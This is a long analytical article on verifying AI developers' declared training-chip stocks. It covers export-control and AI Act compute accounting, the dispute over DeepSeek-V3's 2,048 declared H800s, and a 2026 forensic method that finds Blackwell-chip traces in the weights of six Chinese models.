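A declared stock usually contains several types of chip, so a verifier has to convert them to a common unit. Researchers often use H100-equivalents, the ratio of a chip's peak speed to an H100's. The H100's peak in dense FP8 is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a B200 counts as 2.3 H100s and a GB200 chip as 2.5. This ratio can't be calculated for FP4 because the H100 has no FP4 peak.

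Measured speedups can differ a lot from this ratio. On Llama 3.1 405B, with 512 chips of each type, Nvidia found that the GB200 was 2.2 times as fast as the H100 when both trained in FP8, and 3.2 times as fast when the GB200 used NVFP4. The newer GB300 was 4.2 times as fast as the H100. Its dense FP8 peak is the same as the GB200's, so it also counts as 2.5 H100s. A developer that declared 1,000 GB300s as 2,500 H100-equivalents would be converting correctly, but on this benchmark those chips would do the work of 4,200 H100s.

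US export rules use another unit, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000 in BF16 (2,250 × 16), FP8 (4,500 × 8) and FP4 (9,000 × 4), because each halving of the bits doubles the speed. The GB300's peak speed, however, triples between FP8 and FP4. Nvidia lists a dense FP4 speed for the 72-chip rack that works out at 15 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, so the GB300 has a TPP of 60,000 in FP4 but 40,000 in FP8 and BF16.

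The score affects which chips a Chinese buyer can get. Under a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the US government reviews licence applications for China case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and it also meets a limit on memory speed. Above those limits, the government presumes it will refuse. The B200's TPP is far above 21,000, but Nvidia's H200 is well below it, at 15,832 according to *BIS Reverses Course*, a blog post by the data-centre company Introl.

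Applicants also have to state the total TPP of the chips they want to export, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulations. A verifier with access to those applications could estimate a licensed stock's combined BF16 peak, in trillions of FLOP/s, by dividing the total by 16, without knowing the mix of chips. A total of 15.8 million, for example, corresponds to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 1,000 H200s. The total does not show whether the chips can also run in FP4, so the verifier would still need to know the chip types to work out the fastest possible run.

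### The European Commission's counting rules

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally under the AI Act, whatever their precision, so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to a model's training compute as a 16-bit one. US export rules in effect give the 4-bit multiplication a quarter of the weight. A B200 has the same total processing performance (TPP), the measure used in those rules, in BF16 and FP4. But at equal utilization, it would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as fast in FP4.

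The European rule suits chip estimates because, like 6ND, it ignores the number format. The verifier can use the reported training compute unchanged and consider the format only when choosing the peak speed. Erben and colleagues give a further reason to count this way, which is that a model trained in 32 bits performs only slightly better than one trained in 16 bits with the same number of operations.

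The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges it accurate to within 30%. For a reported 10²⁵ FLOP, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. On B200s at 35% utilization in BF16, that much compute would take 2.5 to 4.6 million chip-hours. The permitted error in the training compute alone may therefore explain a shortfall of less than 30%.

The wrong format can cause a much larger error when a developer estimates compute from its hardware. The Commission's formula uses the chips' peak theoretical performance but doesn't specify the number format. For its Model H example, the Commission used 989 trillion FLOP/s, the H100's BF16 peak. With the FP8 peak and the same 50% utilization, the result would be 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the Commission's figure. Erben and colleagues avoid this problem by asking developers to document the peak speed at the precision they used and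 to provide utilization logs for the whole run.

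## DeepSeek-V3 and its declared cluster of 2,048 chips

A public dispute over this arithmetic began in January 2025. The month before, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its V3 model and reported that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800s. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $5.6 million. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same peak speed in BF16 and FP8. On 20 January, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1. Investors began to wonder whether leading models needed as much hardware as they had thought, and on 27 January Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion in market value.

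The chip count surprised specialists, and some did not believe it. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, wrote that a model this capable was supposed to need closer to 16,000 chips, in a comment that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* strongly doubted that DeepSeek had trained V3 from scratch on so small a cluster, and called for someone else to repeat the run. Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s and could not talk about them because of US export controls (Fortune, 2025). Elon Musk agreed, replying "Obviously".

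The critics claimed both that 2,048 chips were too few to train V3 and that DeepSeek had tens of thousands of other chips. The chip formula can test the first claim, but the second needs other evidence.

### The sum for V3

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. Outsiders can check both figures from the released files. Epoch AI multiplied the published dimensions of the experts (58 layers, 256 experts per layer, three blocks of 2,048 × 7,168 numbers in each expert) and got 653 billion parameters. Each token goes to 8 of the 256 experts in each layer, which together have about 20 billion parameters. Every token also uses the roughly 17 billion parameters in the rest of the model, for a total of about 37 billion.

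DeepSeek gives the number of training tokens as 14.8 trillion, so the training compute is

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The 2.788 million chip-hours include 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The remaining 2.664 million went into pretraining on the 14.8 trillion tokens. That is 9.6 × 10⁹ chip-seconds, so each chip averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 35% of the H800's BF16 peak. DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in FP8, and the same average is 17% of the FP8 peak. On 2,048 chips, pretraining takes 54 days and all 2.788 million chip-hours take 57 days.

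None of these figures is unusual. Meta also averaged 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip when it trained Llama 3.1 405B. That run took 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, as both Karpathy and Willison pointed out. But it also took 11 to 12 times as many operations, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. A cluster of 16,000 chips, each running at the same speed, would have finished V3 in about a week.

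The declared cluster is also well within the range of sizes that could have trained V3. In the SemiAnalysis benchmarks, 8-bit training on H100s reached 86% of the 16-bit peak, or 77% after a 10% allowance for lost time. At that rate, about 900 H800s could have pretrained V3 in 54 days. At 13%, the lowest whole-run utilization among the documented runs, DeepSeek would have needed about 5,500. Assuming utilization that low could therefore make more than half of the required chips seem to be missing from the declaration.

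In early 2025, Epoch AI also judged it implausible that DeepSeek had under-reported the cost. It found V3's utilization so unimpressive that it instead sought to explain why the run had cost so much, and it attributed the cost to communication between experts. Each token has to be sent to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI calculated that over the whole run, the outward trips in the forward pass would take more than 11 days even if the chips did nothing else. With the return trips and the backward pass, communication alone could take longer than the entire run.

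DeepSeek's engineers explain how they dealt with this in a later paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). They sent each token to experts on at most four servers, moved data while the chips were calculating, and used up to 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication. The paper also shows that DeepSeek used a faster version of the H800 than Epoch AI had assumed. Epoch AI's figure of 23% of the 8-bit peak was for the slower version, which plugs into an ordinary server slot. The figure for the faster version is 17%.

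### Attention and lost time

The 6ND rule leaves out attention, which matters more for V3 than for most models. Zhao and colleagues count about 250 billion FLOP per token for texts of 4,096 tokens, 13% more than the 222 billion that 6N gives. With attention included, the run took 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and utilization was 39% of the BF16 peak.

Their measurements on 2,048 chips give both that 39% and a figure of 44% for the same training speed. The higher figure comes from counting every pair of tokens in the attention calculation, as some software does. A language model relates each token only to the ones before it, so about half of those pairs need no calculation. A verifier who combined 6ND with the 44%, instead of the matching 35%, would conclude that V3 needed only about 1,600 chips.

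The declared chip-hours probably leave out lost time. DeepSeek said that each trillion tokens took 180,000 chip-hours, and 14.8 × 180,000 is exactly the declared total of 2.664 million. The total therefore seems to have been calculated by multiplication, since a log of the hours the cluster spent on the job would be unlikely to give the same number. The speed that Zhao and colleagues report, 272.8 billion tokens a day, is further evidence, because at that speed 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days only if the cluster never stops. If DeepSeek's cluster was productive 90% of the time, as Meta's was, pretraining took about 60 days and utilization over the whole period was 31%. This modest correction makes the declared speed easier to believe.

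Nvidia has since measured the speed of V3's pretraining on its newer GB300 chips at 1,648 trillion FLOP/s per chip. That is about four times the speed DeepSeek reported for the H800, on a chip with 2.5 times the 8-bit peak. The test does not produce a finished model, so it is not the repeat run that The Next Platform wanted. But the measurement comes from outside DeepSeek, and it suggests that DeepSeek's speed was not especially high for this design.

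### Estimates of DeepSeek's other chips

The best-known estimate of DeepSeek's total holdings is around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. It comes from *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), which SemiAnalysis published on 31 January 2025. DeepSeek shared these chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that had founded and financed it. According to Patel and colleagues, the two companies kept the chips at more than one site and used them for trading, research, training and serving models.

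Hopper includes the H100 and the H800, but also the H20, a much slower chip that Nvidia sold in China after the US government banned the H800. Patel and colleagues pointed out that 50,000 Hopper chips are therefore not the same as 50,000 H100s. The table's breakdown by type comes from *DeepSeek* (Allen, 2025), written testimony to the science committee of the US House of Representatives by an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The breakdown also includes High-Flyer's older A100s. The third column converts the numbers using peak 8-bit speed.

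| Chip | Number in SemiAnalysis's estimate | H100-equivalents | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | Never legal |
| H20 | 30,000 | 4,500 | Legal at the time of the estimate |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,200 | Legal until October 2022 |

The Hopper chips come to about 24,500 H100-equivalents, half of what Wang had claimed. Most of them would have been legal. Only the 10,000 H100s would point to smuggling, assuming they were in China.

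The evidence is much stronger for some rows than for others. The A100s are well documented, because DeepSeek described a cluster of 10,000 of them in *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024). For the Hopper chips, Allen says SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources. Patel and colleagues state the numbers as beliefs and describe at least some of the H20s as still on order, so some of the 50,000 chips may not have been running in January 2025. They also mention job adverts in which DeepSeek offered access to tens of thousands of chips. The adverts give some support for a large stock, but the A100s could account for many of those chips.

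Zhao and colleagues, who are engineers at DeepSeek, write that the network they built for V3 could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited them to just over 2,000. This fits poorly with the estimate, because a company with 10,000 H800s would have had enough to connect more. The remaining chips may have been at other sites or in use for High-Flyer's work, but neither DeepSeek nor SemiAnalysis has published enough to settle the question.

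In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained H100s after the export ban and had tried to use shell companies to get round the rules. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*, the number of chips was unknown. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used "lawfully acquired" H800s, Asia Times reported. Nvidia can check its sales records, but smuggled chips would appear there under another buyer's name. In February 2026 Reuters reported an accusation about Blackwell chips, but it concerns DeepSeek's next model, V4.

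### A sufficient cluster and a complete declaration

The calculation for V3 shows that 2,048 H800s were sufficient, meaning they could have done the training run in the time available. It doesn't show whether the declaration was complete, meaning that it listed every chip DeepSeek had. The result would be the same whether DeepSeek owned 2,048 chips or 50,000, so SemiAnalysis's estimate and DeepSeek's account of the run can both be true.

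DeepSeek had already disclosed other chips besides the 2,048 it declared for V3. Four months before V3 came out, it published a paper on its cluster of 10,000 A100s. That cluster had about 1.5 times the combined 16-bit peak of the V3 cluster, so in theory DeepSeek could have trained V3 on this older, undisputed hardware. At the 21% utilization of EngGPT2, a model that was trained on A100s, the training would have taken about 58 days.

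The declared hours for V3 also excluded earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek stated. Allen told the committee that hundreds of experiments had come before the final run and that the $5.6 million figure left them out. He also said that it left out fine-tuning, but DeepSeek's total includes 5,000 chip-hours for that stage. Some of the experiments were large. Zhao and colleagues tested FP8 training on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters before using it for V3. Patel and colleagues add that the model's new attention method took several months to develop.

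R1 required more training on top of V3, and in early 2025 DeepSeek had not disclosed how much. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek was withholding the figure because it would show that the company had more chips than people believed. Epoch AI estimated the cost at around $1 million, but warned that its largest uncertainty was its guess at how many answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek later put the cost at $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, and ITPro's *DeepSeek's R1 model training costs pour cold water* gives the hardware as 512 H800s. At $2 per chip-hour, that is 147,000 chip-hours, or 12 days on 512 chips. If the disclosure is accurate, DeepSeek was not concealing a large cluster by withholding the figure.

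If SemiAnalysis's estimate of 50,000 chips is right, the V3 run took about 1% of what DeepSeek and High-Flyer's chips could do in a year, which left plenty of chip time for their other work. The gap between that estimate and the 2,048 chips declared for V3 is therefore not evidence that DeepSeek lied about V3.

The sum also cannot show which type of chip DeepSeek used. The H100 and the H800 have the same peak speed, so 2,048 smuggled H100s would fit the declared hours just as well. Allen notes that DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide H100s, because having them would be a breach of US law. The evidence for H800s comes from the model's design. Allen cites the industry analyst Ben Thompson, who argued that many of DeepSeek's methods make sense mainly for chips with slow connections. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, avoided splitting individual layers across chips during training because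 the H800's links were too slow for it. Allen takes this as a strong sign that DeepSeek had many H800s and that they were enough for V3, but he adds that it does not prove DeepSeek had nothing else. He also mentions Chinese news reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s.

### Checking DeepSeek's hours against DeepSeek's tokens

The check on V3 has a weakness that none of the outside estimates removed, because both the 2.664 million chip-hours and the 14.8 trillion tokens come from DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had trained V3 on 29.6 trillion tokens in 5.3 million chip-hours and halved both numbers before publishing them, the calculated utilization would still be 35%, and the declaration would look just as plausible. Epoch AI said that its calculation assumed a valid token count, which it considered reasonable for a model of this size.

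DeepSeek had some motive to report low figures. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* argues that DeepSeek's compute numbers were important to the story it told about itself. V3's quality could also raise suspicion, because it clearly outperformed Llama 3 70B, which had taken about twice the compute. Epoch AI attributes the difference to better methods and possibly better data. More training tokens could also explain it.

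But the weights limit how much compute DeepSeek could have hidden. The active parameters are public, so any undeclared pretraining compute must have come from extra tokens. If V3 had trained on 36 trillion tokens, the number reported for Alibaba's Qwen3, it would have needed 6.5 million chip-hours at the same speed. That would take 5,000 chips 54 days, or the declared 2,048 chips about 130 days. To use as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, V3 would have needed about 170 trillion tokens. A false token count could therefore hide a cluster a few times larger than the declared one, but hardly one of 50,000 chips. A cluster that size would have processed the 36 trillion tokens in about five and a half days.

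Nvidia records give the same figure for V3's training as DeepSeek does, but Nvidia's staff probably copied it from DeepSeek's technical report. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cited the records in a January 2026 letter about Nvidia's technical help to DeepSeek. The sentence it quotes, which puts V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 hours, is identical to one in the report's summary. Nvidia's engineers worked with DeepSeek on training efficiency, so they may have seen performance logs, which would be much better evidence.

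Researchers cannot yet tell from a model's weights how many tokens it was trained on. Huang and colleagues have a method for inferring the mix of training data, but they demonstrated it on BERT and GPT-2 Small, which are thousands of times smaller than V3. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* concludes that nobody knows how much information about training data the weights of open models contain.

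A more promising test requires the developer's cooperation. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) builds on the observation that a model predicts text from late in its training slightly better than text from early on. Using the developer's record of the order of the training data, the tester measures how well the model predicts a sample of passages and checks whether the predictions improve towards the end. The correlation is tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but a large enough sample can rule out chance. For models derived from OLMo, a family with public training data, 64 million tokens were enough to bring the probability of a chance result below one in 10 billion.

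DeepSeek has not released such a record for V3. Even if it did, a match would only show that the model had seen the recorded data in the recorded order, so the test is better at exposing an invented record than an incomplete one. A developer that had trained on 30 trillion tokens could hand over the record for only the last 14.8 trillion, and the correlation would probably still appear.

The repeat run that The Next Platform called for would also provide evidence about DeepSeek's token count. The site estimated that the run would take 2,048 H100s less than two months, a trivial expense for the largest American companies. If one of them trained the same design on 14.8 trillion tokens and got an equally good model, DeepSeek's count would be much more credible. A worse model would be harder to interpret, because DeepSeek may have had better data.

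An independent token count would make it possible to test the declared chip-hours. At the 77% utilization limit for 8-bit training on Hopper chips, 2.664 million hours is enough to train V3 on about 33 trillion tokens. Evidence that it trained on more would mean the declared hours were too low. A count of 20 trillion would imply 47% utilization, which is high but possible. If 14.8 trillion is correct, the true chip time could still be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.1 million hours, depending on how efficiently DeepSeek's engineers used the chips.

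## Six Chinese models that carry traces of Blackwell chips

The chip formula could not show whether DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s or on smuggled H100s. In November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published a way to use a model's weights to narrow down the type of chip it was trained on. The method can distinguish the newer Blackwell chips from H800s and H100s, but it would not have settled the question about V3 because H800s and H100s leave the same trace. DePue's group, Unemployment Labs, found traces of Blackwell in six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026. Blackwell chips need a US licence for export to China, and nobody has reported such a licence.

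### How the chip affects a model's starting values

Every weight needs a starting value before training begins. Training software takes these values from a pseudorandom number generator, a procedure whose output looks random but follows entirely from one initial number, the seed. An engineer who reuses the seed and settings gets the same values, and so can repeat an experiment.

*What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the type of chip determines where each value goes in a model's weights. A chip fills billions of weights by dividing the job among threads, which run in parallel. PyTorch, the training software that DePue examined, uses 2,048 threads for each of the chip's processing units if the block of weights is large enough. An H100, H200 or H800 with 132 units therefore uses 270,336 threads. A B200 or B300 has 148 units and uses 303,104, while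 the chips in GB200 and GB300 racks have 152 units and use 311,296.

Each thread produces its own series of numbers. Thread 1 puts its first number into weight 1, thread 2 puts its first number into weight 2, and so on. After the last thread, thread 1 puts its second number into the next empty weight. On an H800, the first round ends at weight 270,336, so thread 29,664 fills weight 300,000 with its second number (300,000 − 270,336 = 29,664). On a B200, the first round includes weight 300,000, so thread 300,000 fills it with its first number. With the same seed, the two chips produce identical values for the first 270,336 weights in a block, but after that they put the numbers in different places.

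### Finding the seed and the chip in a trained model

Training changes most weights too much for anyone to read their starting values directly. But a model's vocabulary can include entries that never come up in the training text, and the weights for those entries keep their starting values almost exactly. The other weights keep a "weak but measurable relationship" to theirs, in the study's words. *SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an academic paper on a different method, also suggests that starting values have a lasting effect. It found that untrained models have small, reproducible biases in their predictions that depend on the seed, and it uses these biases to identify a model after training.

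DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for the one that best reproduced the surviving traces in each model. The right seed with the wrong number of threads produces the right numbers in the wrong positions, so a strong match identifies both the seed and the thread count. A search that large will always find something that fits by luck, so DePue then tested the best combination, without adjusting it, on weights left out of the search, where a lucky fit should fail.

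Unemployment Labs gives the strength of each match in sigma, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds ordinary random variation. A chance match of 8 sigma is almost impossible in a single try, but DePue expects the best of 6 trillion tries to reach about that level. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected figure is slightly above 7, so DePue's estimate is a little cautious. Chance does not plausibly explain the study's matches, because the strongest for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, and the weakest individual test reached 20.

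### Results for the four developers

For each of the six models, the table lists the number of processing units that DePue recovered and the developer's most recent earlier model that matched Hopper.

| Model | Developer | Released | Processing units | Matching chips | Earlier Hopper model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
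| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 148 | B200 or B300 | MiniMax-M2.7 (April 2026) |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | October 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Ling-3.0-flash (August 2026) |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | November 2026 | 152 | GB200 or GB300 | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) |

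DeepSeek's two V4 models came out in the same month with different unit counts, so the company apparently had access to at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Moonshot seems to have had two kinds as well. Most of the weights in its Kimi K2.7-Code, posted six weeks before K3, are from the Hopper period, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. The six models may come from only five pretraining runs, because K3.1-Pro has the same seed as K3 and could be the same model with further fine-tuning.

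The newest models that DePue could read from five other Chinese developers, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun, all matched Hopper rather than Blackwell. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in that model's weights.

### Tests of the method

DePue also ran the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result agreed with the disclosure every time. For one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the method found 152 processing units, and Nvidia's technical report names the GB200 for one phase of training. This is good evidence, but if the 24 models were a random sample, a true error rate of up to about 12% would still be compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level.

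Tests on real chips give more direct support. Antipov (2026), in the Russian security-news article *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, reports that DePue ran standard PyTorch on a B300 and reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's starting values with a correlation above 0.99, 445 of them to the last bit. An H100 could not reproduce the rows. For Kimi K3, only 13 rows of starting values had survived training, and a GB200 reproduced all 13 from the recovered seed. DePue has not published a comparable hardware test for the other four models.

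DePue used to work for a competitor of these four companies, which makes independent checks more important. The code and samples of the weights are public, so anyone with the right chips can repeat part of the work. According to Antipov, nobody had independently confirmed all the findings as of 16 November.

DePue found only one other chip that could leave the same trace, AMD's MI300X. An operator can configure it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, and DePue confirmed that it then produces the same layouts as the Blackwell chips. But Nvidia's and AMD's chips give slightly different results for one of the calculations involved. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue found 377 values for which the results would differ. Owen reports that the published weights matched Nvidia's result in 363 of these cases and AMD's in none.

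That test was inconclusive for the other five models. DePue considers AMD very unlikely for them, because a developer would have had to set up a whole cluster in an unusual way for no obvious reason. If DePue is wrong about the manufacturer, the developer still used a restricted chip, because the US also restricts exports of the MI300X to China.

### Why the type of chip can matter more than the number

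A verifier can compare a model with a declared or licensed chip stock to check whether the training run needed more chips than the stock contains, or whether the developer used a type of chip that isn't in the stock.

To find a mismatch in the number of chips, the verifier needs figures that the developer can dispute, such as the token count and utilization. None of these are needed to find a mismatch in chip type. If the developer has no licensed Blackwell chips, a single one is enough to show a mismatch.

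A declaration can list enough chips to train a model and still omit the type that was used. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days in BF16 at 35% utilization would take about 3,700 H800s or 1,630 B200s. A developer that had declared 5,000 H800s would pass a check on chip numbers even if it had really used undeclared B200s. Only the trace in the weights would show that the declaration was incomplete.

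A developer could also declare the right type of chip but too few of them. Suppose it had declared 300 B200s and the model had a B200 trace. The run would need about 580 even in FP4 at the best documented efficiency, but the trace would not reveal the shortfall, because each chip leaves the same pattern whether the cluster has eight chips or 8,000. DePue instead estimated the number of chips, roughly 500 to 3,000 for each run, from the 6ND rule with an assumed utilization of 35%.

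Knowing the chip type makes the count more accurate, because the verifier then knows which peak speeds to use. Some uncertainty remains, because the verifier cannot tell a GB200 from the faster GB300 by the trace.

The method is much less useful to a verifier for Hopper chips, because legal and smuggled chips leave the same trace. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over*, President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could export the H200 to China, which had not been allowed before. The H200 has as many processing units as the H800 and the faster version of the H100. A Hopper trace in a Chinese model from 2026 therefore fits H800s bought before the ban, licensed H200s and smuggled H100s equally well, so the verifier still has to count chips.

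The method also needs something to compare the trace with, and Ríos and colleagues found that many developers disclose no training hardware. According to Antipov, the developers of the six Blackwell models chose not to disclose theirs. The study therefore shows a mismatch between their models and the US licensing record, not a false declaration by the companies. That record covers chips shipped to China, but not every chip a Chinese company can use.

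### From starting values to training

The trace comes from the chip that created the starting values, and a developer could have done the rest of the training on other chips. PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) quotes DePue's announcement on the social network X as claiming "conclusive forensic evidence" that the four companies had built their newest models on Blackwell chips. The study is more careful and concludes only that the trace supports this "without proving" it. PC Format calls the evidence circumstantial.

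The 24 models with known hardware strengthen the inference. Their developers had disclosed which chips they used for training, while the method identifies the kind of chip that generated the initial weights, and the two matched in every case. This suggests that developers normally start a model on the same kind of chip they train it on, which is also the simplest approach because each chip in the cluster can fill in its own share of the weights. But these developers had no reason to hide their hardware, and a company with access to only a few Blackwell chips could have generated the initial weights on those and trained the model on other chips.

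A Hopper trace is also inconclusive, because it shows which chips a model started on and does not rule out Blackwell chips later. Kimi K2.7-Code has traces of both generations because Moonshot added a part with a Blackwell trace to weights it had created on Hopper. If Moonshot had continued training on Blackwell without adding new weights, the method would have found only the Hopper trace. The latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu and others could also have been trained on Blackwell without showing it.

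Now that the method is public, developers can evade it. A developer could create the starting values on a permitted chip, save them, and load them onto the Blackwell cluster. Overwriting the unused vocabulary entries would be easier, but it would remove only the clearest traces, not the faint ones in the rest of the weights. In February 2026 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek would probably remove technical signs of its use of American chips. DeepSeek released V4 two months later with this sign still in place, so its engineers may not have known about it. Finding a Blackwell trace in a future model will still be informative, but the absence of one will be weaker evidence that the developer didn't use Blackwell chips.

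### Where the chips were

The weights contain no information about where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia leaves the same trace as one in Shenzhen, and a Chinese company can legally rent the one in Malaysia. Export controls "restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it", as the investor Stephen Wu says in China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026).

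The study therefore supports only part of what others had already alleged. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the account. Unnamed sources said the chips first went into data centres in countries that could legally buy them, and that workers took the equipment apart and sent it to China after inspectors had approved the installations. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling and that the idea "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment, according to China Money Network.

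The traces in V4 make it very likely that DeepSeek had access to Blackwell chips, as the sources claimed. They are not evidence that the chips came through foreign data centres, and Nvidia's denial was about the smuggling. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds. To find out which of these chips Moonshot used to train K3, an investigator would need shipping records, the cloud companies' customer records or an inspection of the data centres.

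## Kimi K3 and the range of chip counts that fits it

The Blackwell trace in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 does not show how many chips the company used. Unemployment Labs used the chip formula to estimate 2,000 to 3,000 chips, with a range of 1,000 to 8,000. The right width for such a range depends on how the errors in training compute, utilization and duration combine. Multiplying all the worst cases together makes the range much too wide.

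### What Moonshot has disclosed

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot had published the total earlier, in a launch post also titled *Kimi K3* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* noted that the active count was still undisclosed then. It would have been hard to guess, because each token goes to 16 of the 896 experts in a layer, and the same share of 2.8 trillion is only 50 billion, less than half the true figure. The rest are in parts that every token uses, such as attention and two shared experts per layer. Tim Rots rebuilt the design from Moonshot's description in *Kimi K3 — a from-scratch implementation* (2026) and counted 104.1 billion active parameters, against Moonshot's 104.2 billion.

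The number of training tokens is missing. Nvidia's page for the model lists the size of both the text and the image data as undisclosed. The predecessor, Kimi K2, had 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025). If K3 trained on somewhat more, say 20 trillion, the 6ND rule gives

6 × 104.2 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 1.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A range of 10 to 40 trillion tokens would put the training compute between 0.6 and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

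Attention adds little to this, even though K3 can handle texts of a million tokens. Only 24 of its 93 attention layers compare each token with all the earlier ones, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The other 69 keep a running summary of fixed size, so the compute they use per token doesn't grow with the length of the text. The dimensions in that article imply that the 24 full layers add roughly 2% to the 6ND count for texts of 8,000 tokens. For texts of a million tokens, they would use about three times as much compute as everything 6ND counts. Moonshot started training with texts of 8,000 tokens and lengthened them in stages. If 1% of all tokens came in million-token texts, the total would rise by about 3%, which is small compared with the uncertainty about the number of tokens.

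The number format is only partly known. According to Nvidia's page, Moonshot trained K3 with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations (the intermediate results) from supervised fine-tuning onward. This was quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights during training so that the model learns to work with rounded ones. Supervised fine-tuning comes after pretraining, so pretraining was probably in BF16 or FP8. Rots lists 8-bit activations among the methods in Moonshot's report, but that may refer only to storing intermediate results in 8 bits to save memory.

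### Unemployment Labs' estimates

Unemployment Labs estimated how many chips each model needed by dividing its 6ND compute estimate by the compute one chip would deliver at 35% utilization over two to three months. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it assumed a run of six to eight weeks. Kimi K3.1-Pro, the sixth model with a Blackwell trace, has no separate row.

| Model | Blackwell chips, best estimate | Range | Highest ÷ lowest |
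|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,000–1,500 | 250–4,500 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2,000–2,500 | 750–6,000 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,000–3,000 | 1,000–8,000 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 500–600 | 200–2,000 | 10 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | 1,100–1,650 | 400–6,500 | 16 |

Running 2,000 chips for three months, or 3,000 for two, gives about 4.4 million chip-hours. At 35% of the BF16 peak of a GB200 or GB300, that is enough to train K3 on about 22 trillion tokens, close to the 20 trillion assumed above. At 35% of the FP8 peak, it would be enough for 44 trillion.

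As a check, Unemployment Labs applied the same arithmetic to DeepSeek-V3 and got 2,000 to 2,500 chips, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek had declared. This suggests that the calculation uses the BF16 peak, because 35% of the FP8 peak would give only about half as many chips. The calculation also seems to use a shorter run than the one assumed for K3. At 35% of the BF16 peak, V3 needs 2.64 million chip-hours, which is 2,000 chips for 55 days or 2,500 for 44. A run of two to three months would need only about 1,200 to 1,800 chips, fewer than DeepSeek declared.

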